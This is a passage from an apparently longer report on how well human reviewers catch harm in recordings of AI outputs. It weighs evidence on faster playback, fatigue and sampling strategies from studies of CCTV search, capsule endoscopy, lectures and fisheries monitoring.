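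Later experiments on finding a person in CCTV footage show that people often make mistakes even on short clips. Mileva and Burton (2019), in *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, gave 50 students photographs of a stranger and two-minute clips from a busy railway station. The stranger appeared in half of the clips. Students could pause, rewind and take as long as they liked, and they always played the whole clip at least once before deciding that the stranger was absent.

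When students concluded that the person wasn't in the clip, they were right 70.5% of the time after one viewing and 80% of the time after more than one. The students chose whether to watch again, so the extra viewing may not explain the whole difference. False identifications were also common. With a single photograph, students correctly rejected only 57% of the clips in which the person never appeared.

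Having three photographs of the person instead of one improved accuracy. Mileva, Hancock and Langton (2021), in *Visual search performance in ‘CCTV’ and mobile phone-like video footage*, found a similar benefit from four photographs in one of two experiments. In that experiment, sixty students watched 30-second clips filmed at about shoulder height. Average sensitivity, d′, was 1.44 with one photograph and 1.94 with four, while the criterion fell from 0.21 to 0.03. These averages give miss rates of roughly 30% and 17% under the formulas above. In the other experiment, with 16-second clips filmed from above at a distance, the improvement in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from chance.

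Recognising a stranger is unusually hard, so these miss rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss slurs or violent shots. They are more relevant when a reviewer has to decide whether a generated video depicts a particular real person. The benefit of extra photographs might also extend to other kinds of harm. If so, a policy with several varied examples of a violation would work better than a policy with one, which would be easy to test.

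### Reading video from a swallowed camera

Some of the best measurements of long video review come from *capsule endoscopy*. A patient swallows a pill-sized camera, which photographs the small bowel as it passes through, and a doctor checks the pictures for bleeding, ulcers and tumours. The battery lasts about 8 to 12 hours and an examination produces 50,000 to 100,000 images, according to *A Current and Newly Proposed Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*. Reading them often takes more than an hour, even though doctors play them faster than the camera took them.

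Beg, Card and colleagues (2018), in *How many capsule endoscopy cases can be read before accuracy is affected?*, asked 16 experienced readers and 16 novices to read six cases in one sitting. Each person got the cases in a random order, so a late case was no harder on average than an early one. The researchers compared the results with a reference reading by two experts who had not read the cases back to back.

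Experienced readers found 48.3% of the lesions on average, and novices found 21.3%. The experienced readers' detection rate fell after the first case and then levelled off. The novices' rate did not change significantly, perhaps because they were learning as they went.

Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues (2022), in *New Generation Express View*, put the experienced readers' decline at 20%, but don't specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original rate. Given the average of 48.3%, and assuming that detection stayed level after the first case, experienced readers would have found about 65% of lesions in the first case if the drop was 20 percentage points, or 58% if it was a fifth. Either way, they would have found about 45% in later cases.

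Some of the loss could come from haste rather than tiredness, because readers chose their own playback speed and finished the sixth case about 25% faster than the first. Neither their ratings of their fatigue nor a test of their reaction times predicted how many lesions they found. This is a problem for the Home Office advice to let reviewers choose their own breaks, because people who don't notice that they are missing more have no reason to stop. A sensible compromise would be to require a set number of breaks and let reviewers decide when to take them.

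Other capsule studies give very different baselines. In a small study covered by Becker's ASC in *Physicians find fewer than half of small intestine abnormalities on display*, 17 physicians detected 26% to 47% of abnormalities, depending on how the software displayed the images. EMJ's *Capsule Endoscopy Review Times Cut With AI* reports that conventional reading found 86.4% of 1,550 confirmed lesions. That study had only two primary readers, both certified specialists, according to *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*.

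In a study by Piccirelli and colleagues, one doctor read each full video and a second read a version shortened by software. Experts then re-examined the cases where the two readings differed. They concluded that 78 patients had a relevant finding and that the doctor who read the full video had missed it in seven of them (9%). The true miss rate may be higher, because the experts didn't recheck cases where both doctors had found nothing.

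Miss rates also vary by the kind of lesion. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Wireless Capsule Endoscopy* cites rates of 0.5% for ulcers, 5.9% for vascular lesions and up to 18.9% for tumours and other abnormal growths. Miss rates in reviews of AI outputs probably vary just as much by the kind of harm, so a company that measures only overall recall could overlook a category that its reviewers nearly always miss.

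### When the category of harm is vague

Doctors can usually settle whether a capsule reader missed a lesion by going back to the images, although they often disagree too. In one study cited in the same review, only 23% of comparisons between capsule readers showed good or near-perfect agreement. Categories such as "degrading" or "misleading" are much vaguer, and the video raters in Zhang and colleagues' study barely agreed on ethical questions even after training.

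A reviewer who approves a recording that someone else considers harmful may have missed the harmful moment, or may have noticed it and thought it acceptable. Replaying the moment and asking for a new verdict helps to show which happened. If the reviewer now calls it harmful, they probably missed it the first time, and might benefit from breaks, a narrower task or a second viewing. If they still approve it, they disagree with the policy or have misunderstood it, and watching more carefully won't change the verdict.

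This check takes seconds for an eight-second clip. When the harm is spread across several passages, the reviewer has to replay all of them. Pointing out those passages also reveals the connection the reviewer was supposed to make, so a changed verdict could mean that the reviewer heard them all the first time but didn't connect them.

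## What faster playback does to judgement

Faster playback is the easiest way to cut review time, because most video players already have a button for it. It raises s in the cost formula, and the whole recording still plays. But the reviewer has less time to take in each moment, which could affect three separate abilities: understanding speech, noticing brief events, and judging how good or how deliberate something looks.

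Researchers have tested understanding mostly with students and recorded lectures. Evidence on the other two abilities comes from doctors reading capsule endoscopy videos, crowd workers rating surgeons, and people judging fouls. None of these experiments asked anyone to look for harmful content, so a company can't use them to estimate how much of it reviewers would miss at 2x speed.

### How players speed up a recording

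Simply running a recording twice as fast doubles every frequency in it, which raises voices by an octave. Most players avoid this with *time compression*, which cuts the sound into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long, discards some of the material and blends the rest into a continuous wave. This shortens the recording without changing its pitch. At 2x, about half of the original sound is discarded. Vowels usually survive because neighbouring slices of a vowel are nearly alike. Very short sounds, such as the burst of air that distinguishes "p" from "t", are easier to damage.

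Another method shortens the silences and leaves the words at their natural speed. If 15% of a twenty-minute voice session is silence, removing all of it leaves 17 minutes, which saves as much time as playing the session at about 1.18x. But this can hide silences that matter. If a caller in distress waits eight seconds for an assistant's reply, a reviewer who hears the trimmed version won't know. In video, cutting a silent stretch also cuts the picture, so a reviewer could miss a violent shot that has no speech over it.

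A player can speed up video by showing each frame for less time or by dropping some frames. Showing every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video at 2x requires 60 frames per second, which many screens can display. A player that stays at 30 shows only every other frame, so an image that lasts a single frame has a 50% chance of never appearing. A two-second shot still appears, with 30 of its 60 frames.

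### Understanding speech

In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues tested how much students learn from lectures at different speeds. They randomly assigned 231 undergraduates to watch two lectures, one on real estate appraisal and one on the Roman Empire, at 1x, 1.5x, 2x or 2.5x. The lectures lasted 13 and 14 minutes at normal speed. Students could not pause or take notes. They answered 20 questions on each lecture straight afterwards and another 20 a week later. A separate group of 123 students answered the questions without seeing the lectures and got 41% right.

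| Speed | Correct straight afterwards | Points above students who saw no lecture | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 65% | 24 | 59% |
| 1.5x | 60% | 19 | 54% |
| 2x | 62% | 21 | 53% |
| 2.5x | 55% | 14 | 50% |

Only the difference between 1x and 2.5x was statistically significant, and Murphy and colleagues concluded that students can watch at up to 2x without impairing their learning. That conclusion is a little generous, because students could score 41% from guesswork and prior knowledge. Above that baseline, the 2x group learned about an eighth less from the lecture than the 1x group, and the 2.5x group learned about 40% less. The groups were also small enough that each difference is uncertain by roughly five percentage points either way, so the results for 2x are compatible with no loss or with a loss of eight points.

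In *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio*, Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments, some with sound alone, and found no loss of comprehension even at 2.5x. They still advise against going beyond 2x. Slides or a picture of the lecturer could help, especially at higher speeds, so reviewers checking audio have less to help them than reviewers checking video. *How fast is too fast*, a study of listening at speeds from 1x to 2x, concluded that listeners should expect a loss starting at 1.75x.

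*Examining the Accelerated Playback Hypothesis of Time-Compression in Multimedia Learning Environments* proposed that people learn as much from faster playback until the speed reaches a threshold, and these results fit that proposal. The threshold probably depends on words per minute rather than on the playback setting. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which comprehension of speech without pictures began to decline at around 275 words per minute. A person speaking at a typical 150 words per minute reaches that rate at about 1.8x, while a synthetic voice speaking at 190 reaches it at 1.45x. A company that reviews many different voices would do better to limit words per minute than to set one playback speed for all.

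### Why two meta-analyses disagree

*Increasing Video Lecture Playback Speed Can Impair Test Performance*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 24 studies that randomly assigned people to watch a lecture at normal speed or faster. ScienceAlert illustrates the results with a class whose test scores average 75%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Watching at 1.5x would lower the average by 2 points (about 0.1 standard deviations), and watching at 2.5x would lower it by 17 points (about 0.85). The loss was already moderate to large at 2x.

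Moul (2025), in *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time*, quotes the researchers as saying that the negative effects at 1.25x and 1.5x were "small and non-significant unless combined together". They found no evidence that the length of the lecture or the type of test changed the effect. Age did seem to matter. In one of the studies, higher speeds affected people aged 61 to 94 more than people aged 18 to 36.

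*Facilitating or hindering learning* (2025), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, reports worse effects. Faster playback lowered scores by 0.41 standard deviations on tests of remembering the material and by 0.50 on tests of applying it to new problems. It also increased the mental effort of following the video by 0.59.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. The 0.41 figure is an average over studies that used different speeds, and it falls between the losses at 1.5x and 2.5x in the larger analysis. In the class with an average of 75%, a loss of that size would lower the average by about 8 points. Both results could be right if the smaller analysis included enough lectures played at around 2x.

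The difficulty of the lectures may explain some of the remaining difference. *Facilitating or hindering learning* describes an experiment in which students coped well with easy material at 1.5x but remembered significantly less when the material was hard. The collections also differ in language and design. Eight of the 12 studies were in Chinese, and the selection rules allowed experiments without full random assignment. According to the smaller analysis, publication bias may also have exaggerated its results, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

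The analysis of 24 studies is the better guide because it has more evidence, all of it randomised, and separates the results by speed. On that evidence, people lose little understanding at 1.5x when the speech is clear and the subject is easy. The loss at 2x is less certain. Murphy and colleagues found it to be small, but the pooled studies suggest that it is usually larger.

Reviewing is easier than learning from a lecture because a reviewer can mark a threat on hearing it and doesn't have to remember it for a test. But lecturers repeat their main points and put them on slides, while a slur or a dangerous dose may come only once, in the middle of a sentence. The students in Murphy's experiment were also all fluent in English and heard one lecturer at a time. Reviewers who work in a second language or listen to several people talking over each other will probably start missing things at a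 lower speed.

Noticing distributed harm depends more on the kind of thinking that these tests measure. In the earlier example of a heart medicine and a dangerous remedy, a reviewer at 2x hears the two passages seven minutes apart instead of fourteen, so the first is easier to remember. But the reviewer also has half as long to think about whether the two are safe together. Faster playback reduced students' performance slightly more on problems that required them to apply what they had heard.

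### Noticing something brief

Lecture tests reveal little about whether people notice a brief event on screen. Only one of the 80 questions Murphy and colleagues asked had an answer that appeared in the picture alone. Capsule endoscopy is more informative because a lesion may appear in just one image.

*Optimising the performance and interpretation of Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Beg, Parra-Blanco and Ragunath) reviews an experiment with a 15-minute clip in which 60 frames showed a lesion. Doctors read the clip in nine ways, at 10, 15 or 25 frames per second with one, two or four images on the screen. They detected 51 of the 60 frames with four overlapping images at 10 frames per second, and 14 with one image at 25 frames per second.

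The drop from 51 to 14 exaggerates the effect of speed, because the display changed too. In the overlapping display, each image crosses the screen and appears four times, so the doctor has longer to see it. Missing a frame is also less serious than missing a lesion if the lesion appears in several frames, because a doctor who spots it in one of them can stop and go back.

Another experiment covered in the same review separates the effect of speed from that of display. With one image on the screen, doctors found 45% of lesions at 15 frames per second and 26% at 25. Although the images played two-thirds faster, doctors found about 4% fewer lesions per hour of playing time. With four overlapping images, they did as well at 20 and 30 frames per second as with a single image at 15.

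Showing the same image several times seems to offset some of the effect of faster playback. Viewers in the older CCTV experiment caught less with more screens, but each screen showed a different scene, so the two results are compatible. Reviewers of generated video could try the overlapping display when they check only the pictures. It won't work for the soundtrack, because nobody can follow four stretches of speech at once.

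The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends viewing capsule video at no more than 10 frames per second with one image on the screen, and accepts up to 20 with two or more, according to O'Hara and McNamara (2021) in *Small-Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*. Doctors should go more slowly through the first part of the small bowel. The capsule moves faster there, according to Phillips and Beg (2021) in *Video capsule endoscopy*, and passes the small bowel's only landmark so quickly that the landmark appears in just 10% of examinations.

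*First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* (Safatle-Ribeiro, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the European limit. It describes the decline in detection at higher speeds as small but measurable, which understates a fall from 45% to 26%. Its own recommendation of an average of 10 frames per second won 68% support in a first vote and 96% after revision.

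A company can't apply the limit of 10 frames per second to generated video. Capsules typically take two to six pictures a second, so consecutive pictures can differ a lot. Ordinary video runs at about 30 frames per second, and most frames look almost the same as the one before. In both cases, detection depends on how long the lesion or harmful content stays on screen. At 10 frames per second, a lesion in a single image is visible for a tenth of a second. A two-second violent shot lasts a second at 2x, so reviewers should miss such shots much less often than the capsule figures suggest. But a hateful symbol that appears for three frames lasts a tenth of a second at normal speed and a twentieth at 2x. For content that brief, the capsule results are a fair warning against faster playback, and even normal speed may be too fast.

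Doctors slow the video down where the capsule moves quickly, and that practice would carry over better to generated video. A reviewer could play a static scene at 2x and return to normal speed for quick cuts or crowded scenes. Software can make some of these changes automatically. Beg and colleagues describe a tool for capsule videos that keeps repeated images but plays them faster than the rest. In its only evaluation, which covered 70 examinations, doctors using it missed one of 40 known lesions. The result is encouraging, but near-identical pictures are the easiest material to speed up. For generated video, the software would also have to account for the sound, because a threat can be spoken while the picture is still.

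The effects of speed and tiredness are hard to separate in everyday work, since the experienced capsule readers who found fewer lesions in later cases were also reading faster. Companies that let reviewers choose their own speed should therefore record it with each verdict. Many reviewers will choose a high speed. Among the 123 students who saw no lecture in Murphy's experiment, only 15% said they usually watched recorded lectures at normal speed, although 42% thought it was the best speed for learning. Reviewers with a quota have even more reason to hurry than students do.

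### Judging quality and intent

Playback speed can change a reviewer's verdict even when the reviewer sees everything in the recording. In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers one-minute videos of real robotic surgery at five speeds from 0.4x to 3.6x. The videos came from 56 performances, half of them among the highest rated in a larger collection and half among the lowest. They called the highest-rated group "expert" and the lowest-rated group "proficient", because all the surgeons were competent. Forty people rated each video at each speed on five skills, giving a total score between 5 and 25.

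Ratings rose with speed, by 0.16 points for the expert group and 0.27 for the proficient group with each increase of 0.8x. From the slowest speed to the fastest, they rose by about 0.6 and 1.1 points. These are small changes on a scale from 5 to 25, but most of the scores in the collection lay between 20 and 22, so one point is half of that range. At 3.6x the two groups looked almost equally skilled. Kelly and colleagues suggest that faster playback obscured the weaker group's minor mistakes.

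The crowd workers' ratings of depth perception, gentleness with tissue and two other surgical skills rose just as much as their ratings of efficiency, which speed could reasonably affect. The workers seem to have taken fast movement as a sign of general ability.

Quality raters for generated video face the same problem. They look for jerky movement, sliding feet and hands that pass through objects, and these faults are on screen for half as long at 2x. If every rater uses 2x, a slightly flawed video may look as good as a better one, and the reward model will learn that the flaw doesn't matter. If raters choose their own speeds, a video may win a comparison partly because someone played it faster. The direction of the error is hard to predict, because an earlier experiment by Kelly's group on training exercises found that the more skilled surgeons gained most from faster playback, which would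 widen the gap between good and bad rather than narrow it.

Speech raters who judge naturalness should avoid faster playback altogether. It changes the length of pauses and the rhythm of sentences, which are part of what they have to judge. It can also add faults that a rater might blame on the speech model.

Playback speed also affects how deliberate an action looks. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) reports four experiments with between 81 and 104 people each. In the first three, people watched animated stick figures commit fouls in football and hockey or attack someone with an axe or a gun. Each scene lasted 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The fourth experiment used real sports footage. The slower the video, the more intentional the act appeared, and the trend was roughly linear in three of the four experiments. The paper also cites earlier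 work suggesting that slow motion can lead to harsher punishment because people overestimate intent.

A reviewer at 2x may therefore mistake a shove for a stumble, or a threat for a joke, and approve a recording they would have blocked at normal speed. The experiments used very short scenes and asked only about intent, so they don't show how many verdicts would change. The effect should be largest for policies that depend on intent, such as a rule that allows accidents but bans assaults. It shouldn't matter for a ban on showing a particular symbol.

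Mixing speeds can introduce a bias of its own. A reviewer who skims at 2x and replays suspicious moments in slow motion will tend to be too lenient on the first pass and too harsh on the moments they replay. Reviewers can correct the harshness by replaying the moment at normal speed before they decide, but this doesn't correct the leniency, because they never go back to a shove that looked like a stumble at 2x.

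In signal detection theory terms, a reviewer who misses things because they go by too fast has become less sensitive, and one who judges fast actions to be harmless has a higher criterion for flagging harm.

### Harm caught per hour

Whether faster playback is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces recall. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 twenty-minute voice sessions in the earlier cost example are harmful, and that reviewers, one per session, catch 80% of them at normal speed. The table compares two invented patterns of recall loss. In the mild one, recall falls to 78% at 1.5x and 72% at 2x. In the steep one, it falls to 60% and 40%.

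| Speed | Hours for all sessions | Harmful sessions caught, mild loss | Caught per 100 hours, mild loss | Harmful sessions caught, steep loss | Caught per 100 hours, steep loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3,361 | 80 | 2.4 | 80 | 2.4 |
| 1.5x | 2,250 | 78 | 3.5 | 60 | 2.7 |
| 2x | 1,694 | 72 | 4.3 | 40 | 2.4 |

With the mild loss, a reviewer at 2x catches nearly 80% more harm per hour than at normal speed. With the steep loss, the hourly figure is about the same at both speeds, but reviewers miss 60 harmful sessions at 2x instead of 20. Harm caught per hour is therefore a dangerous target on its own, because a team could miss three times as much harm and still report steady productivity. The capsule readers who went from 15 to 25 frames per second were in almost exactly this position.

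The right choice depends on whether the team has enough hours to play every session at normal speed. With only 1,694 hours, it could play about half of them at that speed and would catch about 40 of the 100 harmful ones. At 2x it could play them all and, with the mild loss, catch 72. A team with 3,361 hours would miss eight more harmful sessions by choosing 2x and would save 1,667 hours, or about 208 hours for each extra miss. That tradeoff may be good for mildly rude replies and terrible for instructions that could kill someone.

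The team could also use the saved time for a second reviewer, since two people at 2x take about as long as one person at normal speed. If each catches 72% and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 92%. Their misses will overlap, because both will struggle with the same mumbled sentence. But the pair would still match the single reviewer's 80% if the second person caught eight of the 28 sessions that the first one missed. Having the same person watch twice is less promising. In another experiment by Murphy and colleagues, students who watched a lecture twice at 2x did no better overall than students who watched it once at normal speed, although a second viewing just before the test helped.

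Faster playback saves little time on short clips, so a smaller drop in recall cancels the gain. In the same example, playing an eight-second clip at 2x cuts the time per clip from 18 seconds to 14, including overhead. Recall would have to stay above 62% for reviewers to catch more harm per hour than at normal speed, compared with about 40% for the long sessions. Raters also need normal speed to judge movement, so there is rarely a good reason to speed up short clips.

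### Testing a speed before adopting it

A company can measure how much recall its own reviewers lose at faster speeds by planting recordings known to be harmful in the queue and assigning them at random to reviewers at 1x, 1.5x and 2x. No reviewer should see the same recording twice. The planted set should also include harmless recordings, to show whether false alarms change with speed.

A test of whether faster playback lowers recall has to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, it needs about 290 verdicts on harmful recordings at each speed to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, and about 1,100 to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. These figures apply only if the verdicts are independent, so a test in which a few reviewers supply most of the verdicts would need more.

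The company also needs separate results for brief and continuous harm, because reviewers at 2x speed may catch nearly every abusive voice but miss many single slurs or symbols that appear for a few frames.

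## Checking a sample of recordings or moments

Sampling saves much more time than faster playback because reviewers skip most of the material instead of playing every recording from start to finish. A company that samples has to decide which recordings to open and which moments to play in each.

### How many recordings to open

Suppose that a share p of a large collection is harmful, and a reviewer opens n recordings chosen at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, so the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of opening at least one harmful recording is therefore:

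**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If 0.1% of clips are harmful, a random sample of 100 clips has a 10% chance of including at least one harmful clip. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 clips and 95% with about 3,000. The table shows how much review time a 95% chance requires at three levels of prevalence, assuming full playback at normal speed and 10 seconds of overhead per recording.

| Prevalence | Recordings to open | Hours, 8-second clips | Hours, 20-minute sessions |
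|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 | 1,007 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 | 10,069 |

The size of a collection barely affects how informative a random sample is, as long as the collection is much larger than the sample. Three thousand random clips are about as informative about a million clips as about 100,000. But reviewing a sample leaves most of the harmful clips in the collection. If 100 of 100,000 clips are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about three of them.

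Often the reviewer finds nothing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n clean recordings a company can be 95% confident that prevalence is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It assumes that the reviewer catches every harmful recording in the sample. For a reviewer with recall r, the limit rises to:

**3 / (n × r)**

If reviewers find no harmful clips in a sample of 3,000, then fewer than 0.1% of clips in the whole collection are likely to be harmful, assuming reviewers catch every harmful clip they check. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 clips in a collection of a million. The company needs to calculate a separate upper limit for each kind of harm, because reviewers catch some kinds more often than others. For example, if they catch only 20% of hateful symbols that appear for a few frames, finding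 none in the sample shows only that fewer than 0.5% of clips contain one.

A company can use planted recordings to estimate r. *Detecting seabird captures via video observation* describes a similar trial on fishing boats, where researchers attached known numbers of imitation seabirds to the lines and counted how many the reviewers spotted in the footage. The main reviewer found 88.7%, and combining several reviews raised this to 94.3%. The 95% interval for the main reviewer ran from 77.0% to 95.7%, so a cautious company would use 77% as r.

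Measuring prevalence takes far more work than showing that it is below some limit. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) explains how Google samples YouTube videos to measure prevalence, and writes that a sample needs about 100 harmful videos to keep the relative error within 20%. This is because a random count of 100 typically varies by its square root, 10, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 harmful recordings means opening about 100,000, which takes 500 hours for eight-second clips and 33,600 hours for twenty-minute sessions. For YouTube policies that are violated less often, random samples usually contained no violations.

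### Opening more of the suspicious recordings

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of recordings if they check suspicious ones at a higher rate and the company later corrects for the uneven sampling. In *stratified sampling*, a screening model sorts the recordings into groups by risk, and reviewers check a random sample from each group.

Suppose a model marks 2,000 of 100,000 clips as high-risk. Of these, 80 are harmful, as are 20 of the 98,000 low-risk clips. Reviewers who open 1,000 high-risk and 2,000 low-risk clips will find about 40 harmful ones, compared with about three in a random sample of 3,000. Dividing 40 by 3,000 would give a prevalence of 1.3%, which is thirteen times too high. To correct this, the company counts each harmful clip more than once to account for similar clips that nobody opened. Reviewers opened half of the high-risk clips, so each harmful one counts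 as two. They opened one in 49 of the low-risk clips, so each harmful one counts as 49.

On average, this gives the right answer of 100 harmful clips, but the estimate from a single sample can be well off. About two times in three, reviewers will find no harmful clip in the low-risk group, and the estimate will be around 80. If they find one, it will be around 129. The typical error is about 33 clips, compared with 57 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would have to be about three times as large to be as accurate.

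*Importance sampling* applies the same correction to individual recordings:

**Estimated prevalence = (1 / n) × Σ h × (a / q)**

The sum runs over the n recordings drawn. For each one, h is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, a is its share of the collection, and q is its probability of being picked in each draw. A recording with five times the usual chance of selection counts for a fifth as much, which on average corrects for picking it more often. If a is a share of views instead of recordings, the result estimates how often people come across harm, as YouTube's violative view rate does.

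Liu shows that the sampling rate should rise with the square root of the risk. If one clip is a hundred times as likely to be harmful as another, reviewers should open it about ten times as often. Opening it a hundred times as often would leave too few reviews for the low-risk clips, which may contain much of the harm because there are so many of them.

The screening model doesn't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act (2023)* recommends stratified sampling for measuring how much rule-breaking material a platform misses. It explains that a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still make the final decisions. This holds only if every recording has some chance of being selected. If reviewers never open recordings that the model labels safe, no correction can account for the harm in them.

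Liu therefore suggests drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample without regard to the score. This also protects against uploaders who learn to make videos that the model scores as safe. The image-sharing platform Pinterest adds a small constant to every risk score for a similar reason, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest's daily sample favours items with many views and high risk scores, and the estimate corrects for this. In *Active Measurement*, Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) retrain the model on each new batch of human labels, so that it gets better at choosing what people should label next.

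Reviewers' false alarms can distort a prevalence estimate more than the harm they miss. If F is the share of harmless items that they wrongly mark as harmful, then:

**Measured prevalence = r × p + F × (1 − p)**

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, recall (r) is 90% and the false-positive rate (F) is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by subtracting F from the measured prevalence and dividing the result by r − F. They estimate both rates on items drawn in the same way as the main sample, because an easier test set would give the wrong correction. When people do the reviewing, it may be simpler to have someone else recheck every recording marked as harmful, which in this example would be about six out of 3,000.

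Unfinished reviews create another bias. Liu points out that harmful videos may take longer to verify, so an estimate based only on finished reviews can understate how common they are. The problem should be worse for long recordings, because reviewers who are short of time may put off the hardest cases.

### Review rates in fisheries

Fisheries are a useful comparison because many boats carry cameras and reviewers check only part of the footage. In British Columbia, reviewers compare footage of about 10% of the fishing events on each trip with the crew's logbook. According to *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009), they pick one event at random from a trip of up to 14 events, two from a trip of 15 to 24, and so on. If their counts match the logbook closely enough, the logbook becomes the official record. If not, they may review the whole trip's footage at the boat's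 expense.

Stanley and colleagues compare the system to the radar traps that discourage speeding. If a crew misreports one of the 14 events on a trip, reviewers have only a 7% chance of picking that event. If the crew does the same on ten trips, the chance of picking at least one misreported event rises to 52%.

This kind of deterrence could also work on people who review AI outputs. A company could replay a random tenth of each reviewer's recordings and have someone redo the whole batch if too many verdicts were wrong. The company would have to choose the allowed error rate carefully. Stanley and colleagues worried that a crew could underreport by 5% at each of two checks and pass both.

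A minimum of 10% is common elsewhere too, with higher rates for particular fisheries or boats:

- On the US West Coast, *NOAA Fisheries' Electronic Monitoring (EM) Reimbursement Program (2026)* lists base rates of 100% of hauls for Pacific whiting and at least 10% for bottom trawling and boats that don't trawl.
- In Australia, reviewers check at least 10% of each boat's catches and at least one a month, according to *EM4Fish's Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*. One fishery requires a full review for protected species in areas that matter to sea lions.
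- Another US programme reviewed 35% of footage from experienced boats and 50% from newcomers, according to *NOAA Fisheries' Fishing Year 2022 Audit Model Electronic Monitoring Program Video Footage Review Rate*. The higher rate gave new crews more feedback.

These rates partly reflect what regulators and boat owners can afford, so a company should decide what it wants to measure before copying the 10% figure. Pierre, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *How much is enough?*, used simulations to estimate how much footage reviewers would need to watch in Pacific tuna fisheries. To keep the standard error (how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample) to 30% of the true catch, reviewers would need to watch about 8% of longline footage for yellowfin tuna, a common catch. For the black-footed albatross, assumed to be absent from 99% of catches, they would need to watch about 99% of the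 footage. Sorting the footage by region reduced the tuna figure to about 1% but the albatross figure only to 91%.

A simple formula shows why rare events need so much review. If a collection contains K harmful recordings, the share that reviewers must open at random to estimate K with a relative standard error of e is:

**Share to open = 1 / (1 + K × e²)**

If e is 30%, reviewers have to open about 1% of the collection when it contains 1,000 harmful recordings, 10% when it contains 100, and 53% when it contains ten. The simulated rates for albatrosses and tuna depend on coarse regional data and strong assumptions about how catches cluster, so the gap between them matters more than the exact percentages. Pierre and colleagues also recommend a random review of at least 5% outside the areas that get closer attention, to catch unexpected problems.

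How the sample is chosen matters as much as its size. In *Accurately estimating catch*, Brown, Saccomanno and Gilmer (2025) simulated a fleet of 50 fishing boats a thousand times. When every boat carried cameras and reviewers watched a random 20% of the catches, the catch estimates were right on average. They fell within 19% of the truth for common fish and 34% for rare turtles, although a worked example in the report gives wider ranges. When only a fifth of the boats carried cameras and these tended to be boats with low catches, the estimates were up to 60% too low. When human observers joined a fifth of the trips and crews caught less than usual on those trips, the estimates were up to 80% too low.

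Companies that review conversations with AI assistants face a similar problem if, as with Gemini Live, they only have recordings from users who turned on sharing. Those users may have different conversations from everyone else, and a random sample of their recordings can't correct for that. Random sampling can also be inefficient if the recordings come in clusters. In the simulation, picking whole boats at random made single-year estimates for common fish up to 70% too high or 50% too low. Similarly, ten clips made from one prompt will tend to be less informative than ten clips made from different prompts.

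### Which moments to play

Once a reviewer has opened a long recording, playing a few random windows can save most of the remaining time. Suppose the recording lasts L seconds, the harmful event lasts d seconds, and the window lasts w seconds. The window touches the event if it starts less than w seconds before the event begins, or at any time before the event ends. These starting points cover w + d seconds, so one random window touches the event with a probability of about:

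**(w + d) / L**

If a one-hour recording contains a single harmful passage lasting five seconds, a reviewer who plays twelve 30-second windows at independent random positions, or 10% of the recording's length, has an 11% chance of playing at least part of it. Using seventy-two five-second windows instead takes the same playing time and raises the chance to 18%.

The short windows look better only because the formula counts a threat as caught even when a window includes just its last tenth of a second. If the reviewer has to hear at least m seconds of the event to recognise it, w + d becomes w + d − 2m.

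| Windows played | Some of the harm | At least half of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of 30 seconds | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Seventy-two of 5 seconds | 18% | 10% | Almost 0% |

Shorter windows help with harm that reviewers can recognise from a fragment, such as a hateful symbol that stays on screen throughout a five-second window. Longer windows are better for a sentence whose meaning changes at the end. Pierre and colleagues report that reviewers of footage from Hawaiian fishing boats learned to watch the whole event before interpreting it, because an apparent tangle in the gear could turn out to be a protected animal.

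Short windows also require more jumps between them, which take time. If each jump takes three seconds, the twelve long windows take 396 seconds. In that time, a reviewer could play only about 50 of the short ones, and the chance that any of them overlaps the harm would fall from 18% to 13%. For most kinds of speech, 30-second windows seem better.

A reviewer can avoid overlapping windows by dividing an hour-long recording into twelve five-minute blocks and playing a random 30 seconds from each. This spreads the windows over the whole recording and slightly improves the odds of catching a problem.

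### More recordings or more of each recording

A team with limited hours has to choose between playing a few recordings in full and playing parts of many. Suppose it has 100 hours to check one-hour recordings, 1% of which are harmful. With 10 seconds of overhead per recording, it can play about 100 in full or twelve 30-second windows from each of 973. The table shows how many harmful recordings the team would catch on average, assuming reviewers recognise a harm whenever they play any part of it.

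| Form of harm | 100 recordings in full | Windows from 973 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous throughout the recording | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| One five-second event | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Two five-second passages, both needed | 1.0 | 0.1 |

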